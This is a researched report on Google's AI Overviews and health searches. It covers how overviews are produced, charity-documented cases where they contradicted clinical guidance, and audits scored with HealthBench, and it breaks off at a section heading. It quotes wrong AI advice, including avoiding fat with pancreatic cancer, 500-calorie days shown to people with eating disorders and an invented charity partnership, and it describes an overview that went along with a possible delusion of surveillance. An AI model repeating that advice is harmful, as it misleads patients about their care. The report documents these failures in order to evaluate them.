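# AI search overviews and health questions: how safe they are, and whether general-purpose tools need medical safeguards

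## What an AI search overview is and how it answers a health question

An AI overview is a summary that an AI model writes in reply to a search. The search engine places it above the ordinary links, without the user having to ask for it. Google's product, AI Overviews, is by far the best studied. It runs on a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, that the company has adapted for search. Each summary links to web pages where readers can check it or read further.

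Someone reading their blood test results might type "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" into Google. (Google stopped showing an overview for this exact query in January 2026, after The Guardian reported that the answer was misleading, but the steps are the same for other health questions.) Liver blood tests measure several enzymes and proteins, including alanine aminotransferase (ALT). None of these has a single normal range, because laboratories use different methods and typical values vary with age and sex. Each laboratory prints its own range beside the result.

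Most of what Google has published about how it turns a query into a summary is in two documents. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) is an explainer, and *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026) covers how the company selects and checks links. Outsiders can only submit searches and study the results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending US queries through an automated browser between 13 March and 21 April 2026, saving every overview, its links and the first page of ordinary results.

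### From the query to the screen

Google does not show an overview for every search. According to Google, one appears where it can add something to the ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also tries to keep overviews away from highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and from "data voids", which are searches with little good material on the web. In the first weeks after launch, it announced "additional triggering refinements" for health, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, but it has not disclosed what they are. Xu and colleagues point out that Google has not published its criteria or thresholds for any topic. It is also unclear when Google decides whether to show an overview. Confidence in a response seems to require at least a look at the retrieved pages, and perhaps a draft, so Google may make part of the decision after retrieving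 pages or drafting a response.

The outside data show that phrasing matters a great deal. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, 64.7% of queries phrased as questions returned an overview, against 9.5% of the rest. The rate for questions that opened with "what" was 60.6%. Longer queries also returned overviews more often, even when they were not phrased as questions. The liver search is nine words long and opens with "what", so it is likely to return an overview. If the same person typed "liver test range" for the same reason, an overview would be much less likely, since only 12.6% of three-word queries that were not questions returned one. These exact rates shouldn't be applied to health searches, because half of the sample was sport and only 278 queries were about health. Published rates for health searches run from about a quarter to more than four fifths, depending on the questions.

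*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the November document's passage on the next step, retrieval. Google's systems check that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then give the model snippets from those pages as the basis for the overview. The model may also run further searches of its own, which Google calls "query fan-out". For the liver question, it might search for the ALT range or for what a raised result means. In March 2025, Google had described fan-out only as a feature of AI Mode, its separate conversational search.

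Google describes the model's input at this step as snippets from the ranked results and then, more loosely, as "web results", which leaves open how much of each page the model receives. This matters for health questions because a hospital page might give a range at the top and explain four paragraphs down when it doesn't apply. If the model receives only the top, it writes the overview without that explanation. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, the only technical requirements for a source are that the page is in Google's index and can appear in search with a snippet. A medical body's page and a supplement seller's page therefore enter the same pool, and the ranking systems have to separate them. Since July 2026, site owners have had a documented setting that takes a whole site out of the pool.

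Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google selects sources for overviews by a different mechanism from its ordinary ranking. That inference may be too strong, because fan-out alone would produce much of this gap. A page that ranks well for a related search such as "ALT range" need not rank well for the user's longer question. Whatever the cause, a reader who checks the overview against the results below it may be looking at a different set of pages.

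The model then writes the answer. A language model on its own doesn't look facts up. Google says it predicts a likely sequence of words from its training data, as MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reports. PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, calls what the model learned in training "static, undated and impossible to audit". The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes. Xu and colleagues class AI Overviews as closer to this method than to a chatbot that answers from its training alone.

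The model writes the response from the results it found, then cites and links to pages that support it, which Google calls "corroboration". According to the passage that Schwartz reproduces, the choice of links also depends on layout and source diversity. The visible links are therefore not a complete record of what went into the answer. Google also says its systems run checks before a response appears.

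Grounding here means how well the page cited for a statement supports it, though Google uses the word for supplying the model with web results. Google argues that overviews generally do not "hallucinate" (state invented things) in the way other AI tools might, because they show only what good web results support. Xu and colleagues tested this by splitting the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and having another AI model check each one against the cited pages. They found no adequate support for 11.0% of claims. The cited pages did not mention most of these claims and contradicted a smaller share. The true figure for unsupported claims could be as low as about 5%, since the checker couldn't read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited.

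An answer can be fully grounded and still be medically unsound. The standard for medical soundness is clinical guidance, meaning recommendations on diagnosis and treatment from a recognised medical body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in England. Suppose the overview gives an ALT range and links to a laboratory that prints exactly that range. The statement is fully grounded, but it can still mislead a reader whose own laboratory uses a different method. Checking claims against links would not catch this.

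Finally the overview appears, usually above everything else and partly folded behind a "Show more" button. When the product launched, 9to5Google (2024) noted that it could push the ordinary links entirely out of view. Sources appear as small icons in the text, as cards beside or below it, or as a carousel. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions* that in October 2026 Google was testing or rolling out cards with AI-written descriptions, so a reader checking a card to see what a source says may be reading a second AI summary. Users cannot switch overviews off, but after each search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only links. The same query can produce different summaries at different times, as Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal observed, and this makes it hard to confirm afterwards what a patient saw.

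### Featured snippets, AI Mode and chatbots

Before overviews, the box at the top of a Google page was usually a featured snippet, a passage that Google's software copies from one web page. A snippet can be wrong, but its words have an identifiable author. An overview merges several pages into sentences that may not appear in any of them. Google still uses both, sometimes on the same page. Hu, Baumann and colleagues ran 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy for *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025). When both boxes appeared together, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases.

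AI Mode is a separate part of Google Search where the user has a conversation with the system, which keeps context from one question to the next. It began as an opt-in experiment in March 2025. It produces an AI answer for far more queries than AI Overviews does, and Google expects its responses and links to differ from those of an overview for the same query, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. The two are becoming less separate, though, as some overviews now include a row of follow-up questions that open in AI Mode. *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel* (Schwartz, 2026) describes this feature as still rare.

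People open a chatbot such as ChatGPT on purpose. They can tell it their age, symptoms and medicines, and it can ask for more. Google drew this distinction early. Its internal draft *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, which the US Justice Department later released, calls overviews "a different experience" from a chatbot. Both formats have safety drawbacks. An overview responds to one line of text, and a query such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" doesn't reveal who is asking or why. A chatbot has more chances to make mistakes in a long conversation, and it may answer without retrieving anything.

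### "Your Money or Your Life"

Google has long treated health as a special case in ordinary search. It classes health among its "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, on which bad information could seriously harm a person's health, finances or safety. Google pays people to rate samples of search results and instructs them to hold pages on YMYL topics to a stricter standard of accuracy and trustworthiness. It uses their ratings to judge whether its ranking systems are working, not to move individual pages up or down. It designs those systems to give signs of trustworthiness more weight on YMYL topics.

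The liver question falls in this category, which Google also applies to overviews. Google says that it has "an even higher bar" for showing supporting information from reliable sources on YMYL searches, and that for many of these searches the overview will tell people when to seek expert advice or verify what they have read. It doesn't say how high the bar is, and it doesn't promise this advice for every YMYL search. Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the bar exists. Health had the best-supported claims of the 19 subjects they examined, at 94.8%, and they suggest that stricter grounding rules for YMYL topics may be the reason. Another possible explanation is that health has more authoritative text to draw on, since the same study found that claims were generally better supported on subjects with plenty of such text.

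Google sells ads inside overviews in a dozen countries but excludes healthcare, according to Rijo. This is one of several rules that its general-purpose search engine already applies to health but not to topics such as film listings. The dispute is over whether those rules are strict enough and whether anyone outside Google can tell.

### Rollout and use

Google introduced the feature in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience, then renamed it AI Overviews and launched it to US users in May 2024. Within days, an overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, advice that Rijo traces to an old forum post. Google still expanded the feature from seven countries in 2024 to more than 200 countries and territories in 2025, and added France in July 2026.

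Google said in March 2025 that its AI Overviews had more than a billion users. Hu and colleagues report over two billion a month by the middle of that year, and Rijo still gave that figure in August 2026. It includes people who were shown an overview on any subject. Google has not said how many of them read the overview or had asked about their health.

Surveys fill in only part of this, because most ask about AI tools that people choose to use. The most detailed recent one is from KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, which polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March. It asked where they had looked for health information or advice in the past year:

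| Source of health information or advice | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Health care professional | 80% |
| Internet search engine | 68% |
| AI tool or chatbot (physical or mental health) | 32% |

The 32% is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the share of Americans who get health information from AI. Someone who typed a question into Google, read the overview and closed the page could truthfully answer "search engine", and KFF notes that much of the public may be getting AI-generated health information without looking for it. The 68% doesn't measure overview readers either, since many searches return no overview and some people scroll past the ones they get. The share who read an overview about their health is probably somewhere between a small fraction of that 68% and most of it.

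A 2026 census by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for children, comes closer to measuring the use of overviews themselves. It found that 75% of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results, according to the non-profit's *Google Search*. This figure covers use for every subject, including homework.

In the KFF poll, the most common health use of AI was looking up symptoms or conditions. But 19% of all adults had used an AI tool to explain a test, a lab result or a diagnosis, and 16% had used one to help decide whether to seek care. Among those who had used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a professional.

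## Cases where overviews contradicted clinical guidance

British charities found most of the well-documented errors in health overviews by searching Google for the conditions they cover and keeping screenshots of the answers. In March 2025 Marie Curie, an end-of-life charity, and the Patient Information Forum (PIF), the UK membership body for people who work in health information, held an online roundtable on the subject. About 70 organisations attended, including some from the NHS. The two hosts and Macmillan Cancer Support then compiled a PIF report, *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, whose appendix gives examples from eleven organisations.

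The Guardian brought the cases to a wide public on 2 January 2026 with an article on misleading health overviews. Its examples on pancreatic cancer, liver tests and eating disorders were already in the joint report, which the British Liver Trust (2026) dates to May 2025. Its vaginal cancer example came from the Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, which also publicised it on its own website. On 29 January 2026, the British Liver Trust said the public could now read the joint report for the first time.

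Google had the evidence months before The Guardian's article. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) says in *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* that it presented the report to Google in July 2025. PIF's director gives the date as May, according to Randall (2026) in *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*. PIF also worked with The Guardian on its series, and Randall describes the newspaper's investigation as based on PIF's evidence, so the article and the joint report shouldn't count as two independent findings.

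A screenshot is good evidence that Google showed a particular answer to a particular person. The charities' screenshots don't show how common such answers are, because the charities were looking for errors and had little reason to save overviews they agreed with. The Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025) summarises a survey of 62 member organisations, but the survey doesn't measure how common the errors are either. Nearly half had seen inaccuracies on their topic, but an organisation that saw one bad overview in a hundred searches counts the same as one that saw fifty. Nearly one in ten (five or six organisations) said they had evidence of users affected by misinformation.

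Less selective testing has produced more favourable results. NHS England's library service compared Google's AI answers with trusted clinical and patient resources and found that they rarely contained invented information. Answers to patients' questions were often clear, and some gave more information than the trusted sources. But the librarians reported that small omissions could be clinically significant, and omission is also the most common fault in the charities' examples.

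### Advice reversed: pancreatic cancer and fat

An overview on eating with pancreatic cancer advised patients to avoid high-fat foods and listed some. Pancreatic Cancer UK, which supplied the screenshot, called this the exact opposite of its own advice.

The pancreas makes enzymes that break down food. A tumour can cut the supply, so food passes through undigested and the patient loses weight. Fatty meals are often the hardest to digest, and patients can respond by eating less fat or by taking replacement enzymes. In Britain, NICE tells clinicians to offer pancreatin, a capsule of replacement enzymes, to people with inoperable pancreatic cancer, and to consider it before and after surgery for people whose cancer can be removed. Its nutrition recommendations don't include eating less fat.

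Pancreatic Cancer UK gives patients more explicit advice in *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?*, which says the cancer itself is not a reason to avoid any food. It advises people who have lost weight to cook with full-fat milk, butter or ghee, avoid low-fat and "diet" products, and take more enzymes with fattier meals.

A patient who follows the overview gives up the most concentrated source of calories when weight is already hard to keep on, and could become too frail for chemotherapy or surgery. Anna Jewell, the charity's director of support, research and influencing, told The Guardian that the advice could "jeopardise a person's chances of being well enough to have treatment". According to NICE's *Quality statement 4*, enzyme capsules can help people keep their weight stable and cope with treatment.

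In Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, Google specifically defended this overview, saying that it accurately cited reputable sources such as Johns Hopkins University, that the right advice on fat depends on the patient, and that the overview detailed different types of fatty food.

The model probably didn't make up its advice about fat. Walsh, a Johns Hopkins nurse practitioner, warns in *Pancreatic Cancer Nutrition* that fried, greasy and fatty foods may cause digestive trouble, and suggests low-fat dairy. UCLA Health lists high-fat meats and cheeses among foods to avoid, and the University of Miami Health System gives patients similar advice for after surgery. But Walsh makes the warning much safer by also recommending olive oil, avocado, nuts and fatty fish, telling patients to weigh themselves every week, and saying that some may need enzymes.

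The trade publisher EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* concludes that the advice "isn't wrong but lacks crucial context". That is too generous for a British patient who has lost weight, whose dietitian may be urging them to have butter and full-fat milk. For an American recovering from surgery, the same overview would be close to what some hospitals advise. Jewell's description of it as "completely incorrect" is therefore accurate for the British patient but too strong for the American one.

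### Context missing: liver blood tests

For the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the overview listed tests and numbers. The British Liver Trust objected in the joint report that the first summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of the pages the summary cited were American and one was Indian.

Normal ranges differ enough between laboratories to change what a patient concludes. According to *Low Alanine Aminotransferase Cut-Off for Predicting Liver Outcomes*, a Korean cohort study, laboratories set the upper limit of normal for the enzyme ALT anywhere from 35 to 79 units per litre for men and from 31 to 55 for women. A man's result of 50 could therefore be abnormal at one laboratory and well within the normal range at another. The charity said results could differ from the British idea of normal by up to a factor of ten, which looks too high for ALT but may hold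 for another test in the panel.

Even the right range would leave out the most important fact, that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease. The British Society of Gastroenterology's *Guidelines on the management of abnormal liver blood tests* (Newsome, Cramb and colleagues, 2018) explains that liver disease develops silently and that enzymes may be normal or raised at any stage of fatty liver disease. It recommends that doctors interpret an abnormal result only after looking at earlier results, medical history and the patient's current condition, though it grades this recommendation as expert opinion, the weakest level of evidence it uses. The tests alone can neither diagnose nor exclude liver disease, as the British Liver Trust's *What is a liver blood test looking for?* also tells patients.

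The reader most at risk is someone with serious disease but normal test results who compares the two lists, feels reassured and skips the follow-up appointment. In The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Vanessa Hebditch, the charity's director of communications and policy, said the overviews failed to warn about this risk. She also said that showing the tests in bold made it easy to miss that the numbers might not apply to the reader's own test.

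A smaller harm in the other direction is needless worry, which the joint report seems to understate. It says that 20% of people with an out-of-range result have a completely healthy liver. Newsome and colleagues cite a study from Tayside in Scotland in which only 3.9% of people with an abnormal value were diagnosed with significant liver disease within five years. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since neither includes people with mild or undiagnosed disease. But the charity's own page for patients says that most people with abnormal results have normal liver function. Abnormal results are also common. At one Birmingham hospital trust, 30% of the liver blood tests that general practices requested in 2016 contained at least one.

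Radiotherapy UK reported that an overview on skin reactions to radiotherapy described redness, which is how the reaction looks on white skin, but omitted how it looks on darker skin. British consent forms now describe the reaction for all skin tones. A patient with darker skin who is watching for redness could miss the reaction.

### Context missing: eating disorders and psychosis

Mind, a mental health charity, looked at searches someone might make while unwell and reported that overviews regularly promoted calorie-restricted diets to people with eating disorders. The example in the joint report recommended eating only one 500-calorie meal on some days. Mind says that eating under 1,200 calories a day counts as starvation. It gives no source for that threshold, but nobody treating anorexia would suggest eating only 500 calories in a day.

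Days of about 500 calories are also a standard part of some intermittent-fasting diets, so the model was probably repeating ordinary diet advice. Mind itself blames the amount of poor nutrition content online. A healthy adult who follows the advice may just be hungry for a day, but someone who already restricts their food sees a recommendation to restrict it further at the top of a Google page, where it looks like settled advice. Unless the search mentions an eating disorder, Google may be unable to tell these two people apart, which is an argument for showing everyone a warning in the answer.

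Mind describes "I'm being spied on" as a common search among people experiencing psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality and may hold false beliefs despite evidence against them. The overview for this search focused on identifying the spy and the need to take the matter seriously. For someone with a delusion of surveillance, this amounts to agreeing with them and listing things to do about it. Mind is concerned that such an answer could encourage the delusion.

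Yet some people who type those words are being watched, for instance by a partner who has put tracking software on their phone, and they need practical help quickly. An overview that assumed illness would fail them badly. It could serve both groups by giving the practical steps and saying where to get help if the feeling is constant or frightening. Mind based its objection on its own judgement of the risk, not on a guideline that the overview contradicts, so this case is weaker evidence of a medical error than the pancreatic or liver cases. It is still good evidence that an overview can answer the literal question without addressing what the person asking needs.

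Mind also found smaller errors. An overview for "manic episode" said that mania lasts for a week, when a week is the minimum for an episode to count as mania. A family that believed this might wait for the episode to end when they should be calling for help. For "hearing voices" and "psychosis", the information was broadly correct, but the overviews did a poor job of directing people to support. One named Voice Collective, a service only for young people, but the link led to ChildLine, a children's helpline.

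### Guidance from another country: the Pap test

The Eve Appeal, a charity, searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests", and the overview listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The charity called this answer "completely wrong". A Pap test checks cells taken from the cervix for changes that could lead to cervical cancer. According to the Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries*, the test is an old type of cervical screening that Britain used before 2019 and America still uses.

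British guidance supports the charity on the main point. The NHS's *Main test for vaginal cancer (colposcopy)* identifies the main test as colposcopy, an examination with a magnifying instrument. Cancer Research UK's *Diagnosing vaginal cancer* explains that there is no national screening programme because no test can pick up vaginal cancer at an early stage.

North American guidance is different. The American Cancer Society's *Tests for Vaginal Cancer* lists a Pap test, along with imaging and biopsy, among the tests that may be used in diagnosis. According to the Canadian Cancer Society's *Diagnosis of vaginal cancer*, diagnosis usually begins when a routine pelvic examination or Pap test suggests a problem. Even in Britain, Patient.info's *Vaginal cancer*, a reference article for clinicians, lists laboratory examination of cervical cells among the investigations.

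"Completely wrong" is therefore too strong. A Pap test can help find vaginal cancer, but it isn't designed to detect the disease and can't rule it out. The overview gave a British reader an answer that fits North American practice, without that crucial caveat. Someone with unexplained bleeding who had a clear cervical screening result last year could think they had already been tested for vaginal cancer and not see a doctor.

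When Tom's Guide repeated the search in January 2026, the overview distinguished between the two cancers. But one correct answer doesn't show that the problem has gone, because the Eve Appeal had found that the answer and its sources changed each time it ran the search.

Other charities in the joint report found less dangerous forms of the same fault, more likely to waste part of an appointment than to harm a patient who relied on them. The Migraine Trust searched for CGRP medication, a newer group of migraine drugs, and got a list that included medicines unavailable in the UK. Other results used American brand names for drugs that British pharmacies may sell under another name. Melanoma Focus produces the UK's national guidelines on uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer. It found that the overview on the disease didn't use these guidelines and instead linked to a 2016 journal article, Wikipedia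 and an American organisation.

### Facts invented

In the clearest case of invention, an overview stated that the Lullaby Trust, a charity that advises parents on safe sleep for babies, had collaborated with a company called Purflo on a baby bed. The Lullaby Trust says it has never worked with Purflo, and that the company sells products that don't fit the charity's advice. A parent could easily take the supposed partnership as a safety endorsement.

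The Lullaby Trust searched its own site, Purflo's site and elsewhere for a page that might have supported this claim, and found none. It may have missed one, and a shop page that mentioned both names close together might have been enough to cause the model's error. Either way, properly checking the claim against the cited pages should have stopped it.

The MS Society's example is closer to a bad inference. In primary progressive multiple sclerosis, disability builds up from the start, while secondary progressive disease follows an earlier phase of relapses and recoveries. The overview presented secondary as the stage after primary, and the charity suspects that the error came from the names. The two diagnoses have different treatments and outlooks, so a reader who believed the overview might pursue the wrong treatment, or give up on treatment because they thought a worse stage was inevitable.

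The charity then published a web page that answered the specific question, and the overview became correct. The charity describes this as retraining the result. More likely, Google began retrieving the new page for that search, which would mean that the model had been filling in an answer missing from the pages it was given. The MS Society caught the error by chance, and it points out that charities short of staff and money can't go on finding and fixing errors this way.

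Lyme Disease Action asked Google, "Is AMR a factor in Lyme disease?" AMR is antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria stop responding to antibiotics. The overview answered yes, especially for people whose symptoms continue after treatment. The charity says there is no evidence that the bacteria behind Lyme disease develop resistance, and it cites a 2023 genetic study in support. Symptoms can persist after antibiotics, but nobody knows why. The overview seems to have confused persistent symptoms with resistance, which gives patients who believe it a reason to press for longer or stronger antibiotics that may not help.

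### Weak evidence overstated

A search for migraine treatments produced a recommendation to use ginger, and a search for "ginger for migraine" returned an overview that, according to the Migraine Trust, seemed to advocate it. The trials the overview mentioned exist, but the charity says that they are old, very small and unreliable, and that there has never been enough evidence to recommend ginger. Ginger itself is unlikely to hurt anyone, but people could spend months trying it before asking a doctor about treatments that work.

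Sarcoma UK reported an overview that seemed to suggest an injury might promote sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. The charity calls this a very outdated idea with no clinical evidence behind it. Old ideas remain on many web pages, where a model can easily find support for a cautious phrase such as "may promote". As a result, patients are likely to wrongly blame themselves or whoever caused the injury.

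Either overview could pass a check of its claims against its links. But neither includes an assessment of how much weight the linked evidence deserves, and making that assessment is most of the work of writing a clinical guideline.

### Google's reply

Google told The Guardian that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and were about as accurate as featured snippets. It also told Tom's Guide that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". The clinicians had used a framework for credible sources developed by the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body. They also felt that the overviews included guidance on when it was important to seek expert advice.

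The complaint about screenshots is reasonable, since a screenshot may miss a caveat behind the "Show more" button. This could matter in the liver case, where much of the objection is to a missing warning. But readers who don't press the button also miss the caveat, and a warning about false reassurance does little good if they see it after they have been reassured.

Reputable links are a weaker defence. The overview in the pancreatic case included them, and its advice was still wrong for many of its likely readers. Some links were also less reputable. Bupa, a health insurer and care provider, found that an overview on vaping cited a dental website that had copied Bupa's own article. The copied text was sound, but citing it instead of the original shows that the system did not select the source for its medical authority.

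"In many instances" also means there may be other instances, which the statement doesn't identify. The claim of parity with featured snippets is about averages, so it could be true even if every one of the charities' examples is also true. It also isn't very reassuring unless snippets were already accurate enough on health.

### Reports since January 2026

Google's removal of the liver overview also covered at least one close variant of the query, but The Independent reported that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews. Google said it was reviewing those examples. The British Liver Trust welcomed the removal on 29 January but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading answer.

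The Eve Appeal has since tested how ChatGPT responds to leading symptoms of gynaecological cancers, publishing the results in April as *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about 'red-flag' symptoms* (2026). Randall reports that staff posed as patients in 25 scenarios, and that ChatGPT failed to identify ovarian and vulval cancer as possible causes of their symptoms. The charity also found outdated information and inappropriate medical advice. Overly short queries are unlikely to explain the missed cancers, since a chatbot can ask for more detail.

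## What audits of health overviews have measured

An audit gives a better idea of how often health overviews go wrong than the charities' screenshots do, because the researchers choose the questions in advance, send them all to Google and assess every answer. The result still depends on which questions they choose and what they count as a good answer.

Two large audits deal only with health. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. They saved each overview, the pages it cited and the first five ordinary results, and used software to mark them. Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care on 8 and 9 April 2025. They judged by hand whether the answers were consistent, relevant and cautious, but didn't check them against clinical guidance.

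Hu and colleagues started from a public log of Bing searches, so their questions are short and ordinary, such as "how long does baby acne last?" Agnoli and colleagues took theirs from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing chatbots. Half of these questions have 31 words or more. In 1,445 cases, the researchers joined several user messages from one conversation into a single long query.

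Few people search Google like that, although the researchers argue that queries have grown longer since AI answers arrived. When they repeated the main analyses on 1,714 single-message questions of 44 words or fewer, the combined score for accuracy and completeness rose only from 39.3% to 39.6%. This suggests that the very long questions did not skew the results much, but it is little evidence about a nine-word search like the one on liver blood tests, and even less about a search like "lft reference range".

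The length of the questions is probably also why Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. Hu and colleagues got one for 84% of their searches. Xu and colleagues got one for only 26.6% of the health queries in their sample of trending searches, most of which were not phrased as questions.

### How HealthBench marks an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion consists of something the answer should or shouldn't contain, a number of points, and a mark for whether the answer met it. The points range from −10 to 10. One criterion deducts 8 points for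 recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a child's fever. An invented rubric might give 7 points for saying that a feverish young baby needs a doctor, 5 for listing warning signs and 3 for suggesting fluids. It might take off 8 for recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, here 15. An answer that includes the advice about seeing a doctor but also recommends aspirin gets (7 − 8)/15, or about −7%. Without the aspirin advice, it would get 7/15, or about 47%, even though everything in it would be true.

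A HealthBench score therefore measures how much of what physicians wanted is in an answer, minus penalties for what they didn't want. It is not the percentage of the answer that is correct.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one rubric item is worth more than another and has no formal link to guidelines or graded evidence. On a disputed question, such as the one about fat and pancreatic cancer, the same overview could therefore score higher or lower depending on which physicians wrote the rubric.

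### More left out than wrong

Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points across all criteria. They scored much higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%). Accuracy here means medically correct content, with suitable hedging where the evidence is uncertain. Completeness covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that a physician would expect to tell a patient.

Agnoli and colleagues found that even on accuracy, overviews lost 89% of the points they missed by leaving out correct content, and only 11% by stating something wrong. So the 54.2% accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of what overviews tell people is false. The omissions fit what the charities and the NHS librarians reported.

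The completeness score is probably somewhat harsh, because the average overview had 283 words and HealthBench's rubrics were made for chatbot answers that are slightly longer. Longer overviews scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.14), so length alone probably does not explain a score as low as 21.6%.

 Readers who don't press "Show more" also get less than the grader did, because the researchers marked the full text.

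Some of the other criteria suit a chatbot better than a search page. Overviews scored 32.3% for context awareness, which includes noticing that a question lacks a crucial detail and asking for it. An overview can't ask for the detail before answering, but it can explain what the answer depends on.

Overviews appeared to do far better on simple questions, scoring 76.7% for accuracy and completeness, against 28.8% on questions of medium complexity and 35.7% on the most complex. Much of this gap comes from how the answers were marked. Agnoli and colleagues measured a question's complexity by the number of criteria in its rubric, and the shortest rubrics consist largely of general criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations. Overviews met 91% of the general criteria but only 43% of the criteria that physicians wrote for a particular question.

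### Specific errors behind a good general score

In the audit, 93.4% of overviews passed a general check for factual errors, yet 22.2% contained at least one specific claim that physicians had listed as inaccurate or potentially harmful.

The figures cover different sets of overviews, since 861 rubrics included the general check and 2,065 listed a specific claim to avoid. The grading task differs more. Agnoli and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide whether each overview met each criterion. The model has to find errors by itself for the general check, but for a specific criterion it only has to recognise an error that a physician has already described. In one case the error was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, which looks responsible to a grader unfamiliar with the drug.

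Among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% contained one of the listed claims. The 93.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that overviews are free of errors, and quoting it alone makes them look safer than they are.

The 22.2% applies only to questions for which physicians had anticipated an error. The same cases (about 458) make up roughly 13% of all 3,474 overviews that the researchers marked. The true share with a serious error could be higher, because the other rubrics listed no errors to look for, or lower, because the figure counts every listed claim equally, whether the penalty was one point or ten.

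It is also unclear how well the grader, GPT-4.1, applies criteria that physicians wrote for one particular conversation. These make up 85% of the audit's criteria, including all of those behind the 22.2%. A comparison with physicians tested only HealthBench's 34 general criteria. In that sample of 3,000 answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

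Other work with HealthBench suggests that the choice of grading model could matter. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a different grading model was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on question-specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the same systems did better under a second grader, so changing the grader may move the scores without changing the ranking. This is less reassuring for Agnoli and colleagues' results because they graded only one system. They also warn against treating their figures as absolute measures of quality.

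The results also varied by type of question. HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes:

| Theme | Score for accuracy and completeness | Overviews with a listed error |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Responding under uncertainty | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Fitting the answer to the user's expertise | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Giving the right depth of detail | 36.3% | 35.4% |
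| Health data tasks | 35.8% | 16.4% |
| Seeking missing context | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Global health | 19.5% | 18.3% |

The last column covers only overviews whose rubric listed an error, and some of those groups are small (55 overviews for health data tasks, 146 for emergency referrals). Global health has by far the lowest score. Its questions call for advice that fits local guidelines and conditions, which the overviews on Pap tests and migraine drugs also failed to give British readers. The test was hard, though, because the researchers set every search to the United States, so Google had reason to answer for an American unless the question named another country.

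### Advice to see a doctor

The audit's best result was for emergencies. Of 413 overviews on emergency-referral questions, 94.9% directed the person to care with appropriate urgency. The other 21 did not, and Agnoli and colleagues note that any failure may be unacceptable in an emergency. They don't report how many of the 21 understated the urgency and how many overstated it.

Graders also have to rely heavily on their own judgement to decide what counts as "appropriate". *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion too vague to apply without further judgement. The figure is more reliable for crushing chest pain than for a headache that might be serious.

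These referrals also explain why scores rose with the risk of the question, from 26.7% for low-risk questions to 52.4% for high-risk ones. When the researchers removed every criterion about seeking care, the high-risk score fell to 35.9%, below the 41.3% for medium-risk questions. Google's system seems good at recognising emergencies and sending people to help, but much worse at the rest of the answer.

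Hu and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. Only 11% of the overviews in their audit contained a safeguard cue, meaning any suggestion to consult a health professional. Nine percent of the overviews presented this as important or necessary, and 2% as an option. Only 7% of featured snippets contained a safeguard cue.

The two findings are compatible, because few searches about baby care are emergencies. Parents don't need a doctor to tell them when babies start eating cereal, and if they saw a warning under every such answer, they would soon learn to ignore warnings. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which answers need a cue. Their figures suggest that Google adjusts for risk to some extent, although most answers lacked firm advice to consult a professional even when the question was about safety. Such advice appeared in 13% to 21% of answers to the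 set of yes-or-no questions that they reworded to ask whether something was safe or unsafe, and in no more than 9% of answers to any type of question in the rest of the sample.

### Which pages overviews cite

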